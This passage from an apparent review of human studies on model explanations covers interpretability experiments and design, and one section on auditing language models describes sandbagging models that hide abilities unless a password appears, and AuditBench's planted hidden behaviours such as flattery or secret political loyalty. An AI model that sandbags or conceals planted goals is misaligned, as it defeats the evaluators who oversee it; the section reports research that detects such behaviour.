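Professionals might be expected to do better than lay testers. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six earlier interviews had shown which problems come up in such work, and the researchers built these into the data or the questions:

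| Problem | Example | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | The data came from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence for debugging | Only 20 misclassified people to learn from | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two ways | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into bands such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
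| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

On average, people found about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the questions pointed them to the affected features and any mention of confusion or a need for more checks counted as finding one. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike in income at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

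Six of the 11 participants used a generalised additive model, a transparent model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP, a feature attribution method, on a set of decision trees. Nobody worked without a tool, so the figures don't show whether the tools helped or hindered.

A survey of 197 data scientists came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Everyone judged the same model, but some saw the tool's real charts and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People shown the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it, and few in either group voiced suspicions. Overall, about two thirds rated it favourably for deployment. One person still found the scrambled charts plausible, writing that the listed traits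 indicated high income, "which makes actual sense".

People using the additive model read the charts more accurately than those using SHAP and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This is some evidence for the clear model, although the two tools differed in their charts as well as the models they displayed.

### Accurate details that hide a bad rule

True information can also distract people from a flaw, not just false information like scrambled charts. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. It was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone passes.

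The 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. All saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw the statistics as well as charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information on the screen was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also reported trusting it more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people raised a concern about race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Three people in the study came partly close to identifying the rule, and nobody identified it fully.

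Because the design matched predictions across groups, the extra material must have caused the rise in agreement. No group was shown that the model used only race and gender, so the study did not test a good explanation. Displaying the rule clearly in one line would presumably have exposed the discrimination at once. The study shows how easily a designer could make a discriminatory model look respectable without displaying anything false.

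### Editing a review to lower the model's confidence

Whether people say they would deploy a model depends on how cautious they are as well as on what they have learned about it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a more direct test, in which 173 people tried to manipulate models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classifying such reviews on their own are right only about 60% of the time.

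For each review, participants first guessed the model's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in its answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "we", but they could not add a complaint about a rude receptionist. The model's answer and confidence updated as they typed. Participants saw one test review without explanations after every two training reviews with them, for a total of 20 training and 10 test reviews.

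One model was a logistic regression that gave each word a coefficient. The other was BERT, a neural language model. Both were right on nearly 90% of reviews. About 25 people worked in each condition:

| Model and explanation in training | Model's answer guessed correctly | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 points | 5.9 points |
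| Regression, coefficients | 54.5% | 21.3 points | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 points | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 10.4 points |
| BERT, coefficients from a simpler model | 60.5% | 22.6 points | 14.9 points |
| BERT, the same plus lists of words | 55.7% | 29.9 points | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, so a simulation test alone would have found no benefit. Editing did separate the methods, because the regression's coefficients helped a great deal while they were on screen and a little afterwards. Arora and colleagues call the later gain significant, but their estimate of 2.9 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0, so it is borderline.

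LIME and integrated gradients are local explanations, which score the words of one review at a time. Neither helped people manipulate BERT once the highlights were gone. The researchers also trained a simpler linear "student" model to copy BERT's answers on about 13,700 other reviews, and it matched BERT 88.2% of the time. Highlights based on the student's coefficients, together with the 20 words it linked most strongly to each class, did help, improving the test result by 14.3 points (interval 8.7 to 19.9).

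People did use LIME's highlights. About two thirds of their first word substitutions fell on the top fifth of highlighted words, but editing LIME's words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words chosen by the better methods. The lists probably also helped because a word that signals a fake review in general is useful on the next review, while a highlight may apply only to the current one.

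The groups without explanations could also query the model as they typed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation well for each model. It doesn't show that the regression is easier to understand than BERT, because the two models gave different answers. Participants never had to say whether a rule was bad, but someone who finds that mentioning family makes a review look fake to the model has learned the kind of fact that a person checking the model would need.

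### People auditing language models

Modern language models can have faults that are much harder to spot than reliance on a snowy background. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run at the UK AI Security Institute with partners. The planted fault was sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities on a test. The affected models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password.

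A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. It could also give any of them harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives, to provoke false alarms. Taylor and colleagues contrast this with an earlier game by Marks and colleagues, which had no such harmless decoys. A blue team of the same size then had to identify the sandbaggers. Its access grew in two phases:

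| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main methods | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes of the model's internals | Further training of the models |
| Time limit | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three harmless models. The probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged a sandbagger. They also reacted to the harmless oddities, and the team found their results hard to trust. In the second phase, training a model on one correct answer revealed the hidden ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also improved harmless models.

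The comparison between phases doesn't isolate the effect of any tool, because the same team examined the same five models in both phases and had already spent up to 160 hours on them by the second. Estimating what Guo and colleagues call behavioural value would require several teams, some with the probes and some without, all given equal time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and ten models, counting those from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

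Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got a large enough sample by using an AI agent instead of people. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, using four training recipes for each, which made 56 models. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools (896 investigations per set) and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It always had ordinary chat access and the same budget, so adding one tool at a time isolates that tool's effect.

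With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well. Some helped with the easier models, but sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into more readable parts, added little. A method meant to steer models towards honesty cut success to 22.3%.

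Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could show an agent relevant evidence that the agent then didn't use. Similarly, the dog-breed testers noticed the odd heat maps and still recommended the model. However, an agent's results may not apply to people. In Hong and Roth's experiments, language models gained far more from explanations than human participants did.

The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool which finds behaviours added by narrow training may not find those that arise by accident. The snow classifier learned its rule from 20 hand-picked photographs, and a bad rule in a real model may be much less clear-cut.

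## When complexity and presentation change together

In the first apartment experiment, people who could see the eight-feature formula were off by $261,000 on average when estimating its predictions, while people who could see the two-feature formula were off by $132,000. Both formulas made the same predictions, but the eight-feature formula takes more work to apply and fills more of the screen, and either difference could have caused the larger errors.

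### From two features to eight

Going from two features to eight changed very little for a black-box model, mainly what the researchers told participants about it, since eight arrows ran into the box instead of two. For a clear model, the extra features also added six coefficients to the screen and six multiplications to the calculation.

The 2 × 2 design makes it possible to subtract the part that both kinds of model share. For any outcome, the interaction is

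(clear-8 − black-box-8) − (clear-2 − black-box-2)

where each term is the average for one condition. For simulation error in the first experiment, in thousands of dollars, this gives

(261 − 239) − (132 − 206) = 22 + 74 = 96

Going from two features to eight raised the error by $129,000 for the clear model and by $33,000 for the black box. The interaction is the difference between these increases. If hearing that a model uses more features has the same effect whether or not the coefficients are visible, it accounts for $33,000 of the clear model's increase, and the other $96,000 arises only when people can see the coefficients.

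That $96,000 still combines effects that could come from the extra arithmetic, from searching a fuller screen for the right number, or from doubts about particular coefficients. Only one of the four conditions shows a long formula, and it is also the only one with a full screen, so the four averages can't be used to separate these effects.

The six adjustments that turn the two-feature formula into the eight-feature one provide a hint, because they never changed the displayed price of an ordinary test apartment. People with the clear eight-feature model could have ignored these adjustments and, on average, come slightly closer to the displayed price than with the full calculation. They did far worse than the two-feature group, even though their screens showed everything that group had.

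The six extra lines therefore seem to have hindered participants, but this doesn't show how. Participants couldn't know that the adjustments would make so little difference. The model adds $90,000 for a bedroom, which looks too large to ignore, so many people may have tried to work out the full sum and got it wrong.

### Last on three measures

After the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reanalyzed the first two, comparing the clear eight-feature model with the other three conditions combined. On the ordinary apartments, people with this model had the largest simulation errors, deviated most from the model's predictions and priced the apartments least accurately. All three differences were statistically significant in both experiments. The researchers took this as support for their information-overload explanation.

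| | Clear-8 minus average of the other three | Interaction | Approximate standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, simulation error | $69,000 | $96,000 | $15,000 |
| Experiment 1, deviation | $14,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Experiment 1, prediction error | $15,000 | $13,000 | $10,000 |
| Experiment 2, simulation error | $8,000 | $12,000 | $1,900 |
| Experiment 2, deviation | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
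| Experiment 2, prediction error | $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,200 |

The interactions and their standard errors follow from the published averages and test statistics. (The averages are rounded to the nearest $1,000, so the interactions in the second experiment could be off by up to $2,000.)

The condition with both visible coefficients and many features could come last because each does a little harm on its own, so its rank doesn't show that combining them does extra harm. This seems to be what happened with deviation in the first experiment. Visible coefficients increased it by $11,000 with two features and by $13,000 with eight, so there was almost no interaction.

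Simulation error was clearly higher for the combination than the two separate effects would predict. The evidence for the same pattern in prediction error is fairly good in the second experiment and weak in the first. The differences in prediction error are also small, even in the second experiment, where the largest was about 3% of the average apartment price.

These comparisons were post hoc. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues singled out the clear eight-feature model after noticing in a chart that its errors looked high, and in the first experiment the ordinary test across all four conditions had not been significant for prediction error (p = 0.06). Testing a group because it looked the worst of four makes a small p-value more likely, but that selection can't explain the second experiment's result on prediction error, where the difference is 4.78 standard errors. The result for deviation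 is less certain, especially since the third experiment did not reproduce it.

The invented apartment with three bathrooms, where a lower final price meant a better correction, is an exception to the pattern. These are the average final prices from the first experiment:

| | Clear | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $1.48 million | $1.36 million |
| Eight features | $1.38 million | $1.25 million |

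People with the clear eight-feature model did better here than people with the clear two-feature model. Showing the coefficients raised the average price by $120,000 with two features and by $130,000 with eight. In the second experiment, it raised the average by $14,000 for both models. By this measure, showing eight coefficients seems to have done no more harm than showing two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested deviations, not these averages, so it's hard to say how precise the averages are, but the two experiments agree closely.

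In the black-box conditions, the price people gave was $110,000 lower with eight features than with two, although neither version showed coefficients. This may be because the eight features include bedrooms. People may have expected a model that uses bedrooms to account for the apartment having only one, guessed a lower prediction, and then stayed near their own guess. If so, the number of features affects people's beliefs about the model as well as their workload.

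### Features that may have put people off

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differed in other ways. People with the two-feature model could see six features that it ignored, and may have thought it too simple to trust. The researchers suggest that participants might have viewed it differently if they had been told that the other six features wouldn't improve its accuracy. They add that bathrooms and square footage may seem a less natural pair than, say, bedrooms and bathrooms.

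The eight-feature model had a different problem. Its coefficient for total rooms is −25,000, so an extra room appears to make an apartment cheaper. But a bedroom also counts as a room, so an extra bedroom raises the predicted price by $65,000, which is $90,000 for the bedroom minus $25,000 for the room. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that some people may have found the negative coefficient confusing or taken it for a mistake. The model also adds $100,000 for each mile from the subway, which probably looked at least as strange, since people often pay more to live near a station.

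Only people with the clear eight-feature model could see these coefficients. The interaction therefore includes any distrust the coefficients caused, along with the effects of the arithmetic and the crowded screen. An eight-feature model whose coefficients all had the expected signs might have produced a smaller interaction.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A model can be complex in ways other than its number of features. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these using decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so participants could not answer from experience. One rule recommended certain foods for an alien who was calm, or who was nodding on a sunny day.

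Participants worked out what the rules recommended, checked a recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time. In their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), they describe what they held constant:

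| What varied | Values | What stayed the same | Extra time for each one added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2, 5 or 10 | Each relevant fact appeared three times | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Items in each rule's recommendation | 2 or 5 | Each relevant fact appeared three times | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| New concepts | 1, 3 or 5 | Four rules, three items in each recommendation | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
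| Repetitions of a relevant fact | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Six rules, three items in each recommendation | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds |

Here a new concept is a combination of facts that the rules use as a unit, such as "calm or nodding" given its own name. New concepts slowed people down most, and their effect was significant in both domains, meals and medicines. After correction for the number of tests, model size had a significant effect on speed in only one domain, and repetition in neither. None of these kinds of complexity significantly changed accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer.

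The researchers expected named concepts to save time by making the rules shorter, but people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule spelled out the whole combination. Looking up a definition on another line apparently takes longer than reading a longer rule. A designer who introduces named concepts to simplify a model may therefore make it harder to use.

The six seconds may come from the compulsory step that each new concept added, rather than from the new idea itself. Participants could skip a rule that didn't apply to their alien, but Lage and colleagues made every new concept necessary for the right answer. A named concept also takes up an extra line, but an extra rule added only about a second, so the added length probably explains little of the effect.

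Calculating the eight-feature apartment sum exactly requires using every coefficient, so each coefficient is also a required step. If required steps slow people down, six extra lines that people could safely ignore would do much less harm than six extra coefficients.

Of the 900 people recruited, only 367 remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. People who find such rules difficult might have made more mistakes as complexity increased.

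### Showing more or less of the same model

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, varied how many features people saw without changing the model. Their 796 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, compared pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. The researchers trained one model in each pair on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings. The New York model was always more accurate, and participants had to identify it without knowing which city's listings each model was trained on.

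Each participant made ten choices. Each time, they saw one listing, both models' predictions with their errors, and a bar chart of each model's most important features. The number of features in the charts varied at random between 1 and 19 from one choice to the next.

The researchers assigned each participant one of four kinds of chart. Two showed the coefficients of ridge or lasso regressions, which are linear models that keep their coefficients small. A third used SHAP, the attribution method that some data scientists had used in the study by Kaur and colleagues. The fourth was a placebo explanation with random features and bars. Half the participants saw models built on 19 numerical features (the "dense" data). For the other half, the researchers added eight features, mostly categories such as room type (the "sparse" data).

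Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features shown affected people's choices. They estimated the effect at 0.02 on a log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If that is the effect of one extra feature, the result doesn't rule out a large effect when 18 are added. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing correctly when shown one feature could have anywhere from about a 37% to a 75% chance when shown 19.

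It is also hard to compare with the apartment experiments because the tasks differ. Calculating a prediction requires processing every coefficient, but someone choosing the better of two models may look only at the longest bars.

### What the placebo revealed

These are the shares of correct choices, along with how far the better model of each pair was ahead on the New York test:

| Chart | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Lead in test score, dense data | Lead in test score, sparse data |
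|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | | |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Random bars contain no information about which model is better, so the placebo groups, who saw these bars, should have been right half the time. On the sparse data, they were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people chose whichever model had the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy gives the right answer for 5 of the 10 dense listings and 6 of the 10 sparse ones, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' scores. The match supports this explanation, but the researchers describe it as speculation that needs its own experiment.

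The SHAP result was a gain of 9.3 percentage points over the placebo. Without the placebo, it would have looked like a gain of 19.5 points over guessing. On the same data, people with the ridge charts did 13.5 points worse than people with random ones.

Even those differences may come from the models rather than the charts, because the ridge, lasso and SHAP groups judged different pairs of models. On the sparse data, the better SHAP model had by far the largest lead in accuracy. On the dense data, the two ridge models were almost equally accurate, so there was hardly any difference to detect. The prediction-matched design removes this confound. Accuracy doesn't explain everything, since people with SHAP charts did poorly on the dense data even though the better model had a sizeable lead, but the table can't show which kind of chart is best.

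Dinu and colleagues also set out to challenge the assumption that any explanation is better than none, but they couldn't test this directly because they had no group without an explanation. A placebo group can't replace such a group, because random bars might distract people from useful information.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, included both kinds of control group. They recruited 1,150 people for three image tasks, including a version of the test with wolves and huskies. Participants studied three batches of five images, each shown with the classifier's answer. After each batch, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without explanations. As in the experiment from *Sparks of Explainability*, the placebo highlighted whatever stood out visually.

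The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanation helped. They tested six attribution methods, including these three:

| | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
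| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the placebo scores fit this only for the animals. On the leaves, the placebo group did slightly better than people without an explanation. All three differences are small, but they show why a study needs both control groups. On the wolves and huskies, Saliency scored 0.11 above the placebo but only 0.06 above no explanation, and the 0.06 difference was not statistically significant.

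### Simple pictures and difficult tasks

Colin and colleagues also asked whether simpler heat maps are more useful. They measured a map's complexity by how much JPEG compression shrank it. A map with a few smooth patches compresses more than one with thousands of scattered dots. On the wolves and huskies, simpler maps were clearly more useful. On the leaves, the pattern was inconclusive, and on the foxes no method helped.

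This is a correlation across six methods, and nobody varied complexity alone. The methods that produce simple maps also differ in how the highlighted pixels are selected, so complexity and content change together, as they do in the eight-feature formula. The researchers could have isolated complexity by smoothing one method's maps to different degrees.

The leaf results suggest that simpler explanations aren't always better. Saliency was one of the least useful methods for the wolves and huskies, but it tied for the best score on the leaves. A rough patch is enough to show that a classifier is relying on the snow. Telling the leaves apart depended on details such as veins and edges, which a smooth patch would probably hide.

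Complexity also didn't explain why nothing helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that the visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. If a heat map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn that the classifier uses the ears but not which feature of the ears it responds to. A simpler map wouldn't show that feature either.

### The same words, read and heard

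Presentation can matter even when the explanation stays the same. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had people judge answers from a system that looks up facts in Wikipedia. Each person accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them correct. They gained 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

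The explanation was either the single sentence containing the answer or the whole passage around it. Some people read it on a screen and others heard a computer voice read it aloud. Each condition had 75 people:

| | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Whole passage | 77.6% | 70.4% |

People judged answers correctly 77.6% of the time when they read the passage and 70.4% when they heard it (p < 0.01). The words were identical, so the medium must account for the difference. People did about equally well with the single sentence in both media, and over 90% rated the voice as good or excellent, so the voice doesn't seem to have been the problem. Listeners can't skim a passage or go back to a part they missed. Nearly 65% of them found the passage too long, while over 85% of readers thought the length was right.

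The interaction formula from the apartment experiments also applies here. Scores were 7.2 percentage points lower when people heard the passage instead of reading it, but 0.9 points higher when they heard the sentence instead of reading it, so the interaction is 8.1 points. A researcher who tested the explanations only by voice would conclude that the extra text does harm, while one who tested them only on a screen would find no clear difference, since the readers' 2.9-point gain from the passage was not significant.

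González and colleagues also tested a spoken summary that packed more of the passage into the length of a single sentence. People were right 71.3% of the time with the summary, compared with 75.6% with the original sentence, and more of them called the summary long. Matching two explanations by length therefore doesn't make them equally easy to take in. (The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, so differences in wording could also have contributed.)

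### Varying model size and display separately

Another apartment experiment could separate the effect of a longer formula from the effect of a fuller screen by adding three conditions to the original four. Two of the new conditions would use filler lines, which look like the lines for coefficients but play no part in the formula. A filler line might give the number of past sales that have a feature on record, such as "Bedrooms: 3,214 sales".

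| Condition | Features the model uses | What the screen shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear two-feature | 2 | 2 coefficients |
| Padded two-feature | 2 | 2 coefficients and 6 filler lines |
| Shortened eight-feature | 8 | 2 coefficients, with a note that 6 others are hidden |
| Clear eight-feature | 8 | 8 coefficients |
| Placebo eight-feature | 8 | 8 filler lines |
| Black-box two-feature | 2 | No coefficients |
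| Black-box eight-feature | 8 | No coefficients |

The padded condition is the length-matched control. It has as many lines as the clear eight-feature condition but keeps the short formula. The placebo has the same number of lines and contains no information about how the model sets its prices. All seven conditions would display the same predictions. Each comparison then answers a different question:

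| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does a fuller screen do harm when the formula stays the same? | Padded two-feature with clear two-feature |
| Does a longer formula do harm when the number of lines stays the same? | Clear eight-feature with padded two-feature |
| Does it matter how many features people think the model uses? | Black-box eight-feature with black-box two-feature |
| Does hiding the less important coefficients help? | Shortened eight-feature with clear eight-feature |
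| Do the coefficients do more than any display of that length would? | Clear eight-feature with placebo eight-feature |
| Does a display do anything when it contains no information about the model? | Placebo eight-feature with black-box eight-feature |
| Should a designer reveal all eight coefficients? | Clear eight-feature with black-box eight-feature |

The longer formula also changes how many features people think the model uses, so its comparison needs a correction. Under the same assumption as before, subtracting the difference between the two black boxes removes this effect.

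The first experiment already provides four of the seven averages for simulation error. Suppose that the padded condition came out at either $240,000 or $140,000:

| | Padded condition at $240,000 | Padded condition at $140,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the fuller screen | $108,000 | $8,000 |
| Harm from the longer formula | $21,000 | $121,000 |
| The same after subtracting $33,000 for the black boxes | −$12,000 | $88,000 |

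The original experiment is compatible with a result of either $240,000 or $140,000. If the result were $240,000, the crowded screen would explain nearly all of the gap between the two clear models, and a better layout could fix the problem. If it were $140,000, the formula itself would be too hard to apply, and changing the layout wouldn't help much.

The padded condition would also help resolve the dispute over why clear models made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. If people missed the odd layout because there was too much to read, six filler lines should make their corrections worse. If seeing $350,000 per bathroom persuaded them that the price was reasonable, the filler should make little difference.

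The filler shouldn't list the six unused features with coefficients of zero, though that would be simpler, because a line reading "Bedrooms: $0" would point out the flaw that people are supposed to find. The spoken summaries suggest that filler that takes longer to read than a coefficient would make the padded screen harder than the one it is meant to match. A short pilot could time people reading each version. The researchers should also choose an eight-feature model without puzzling coefficients, and tell people with the two-feature model that the other six features wouldn't make it more accurate.

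With 250 people in each condition, or 1,750 in total, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a $30,000 difference in simulation error between two conditions, and the same chance of detecting an interaction of about $42,000. This sample would be large enough to tell the two invented outcomes apart, but too small to reliably detect the differences in prediction error on ordinary apartments, which were at most $16,000 in the first experiment.

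Colin and colleagues object to simplifying some explanations to make them easier to compare with others. They regard complexity as a property of the explanation, so they consider a comparison that removes it unfair. This is a good reason not to use padded or shortened versions when choosing between two finished products, because users will get each one at its actual length. A bank deciding whether to show its staff all eight coefficients needs only the last comparison in the list. The padded and placebo conditions are needed to find out why the coefficients helped or hurt, for example to predict what would happen with a different model or screen.
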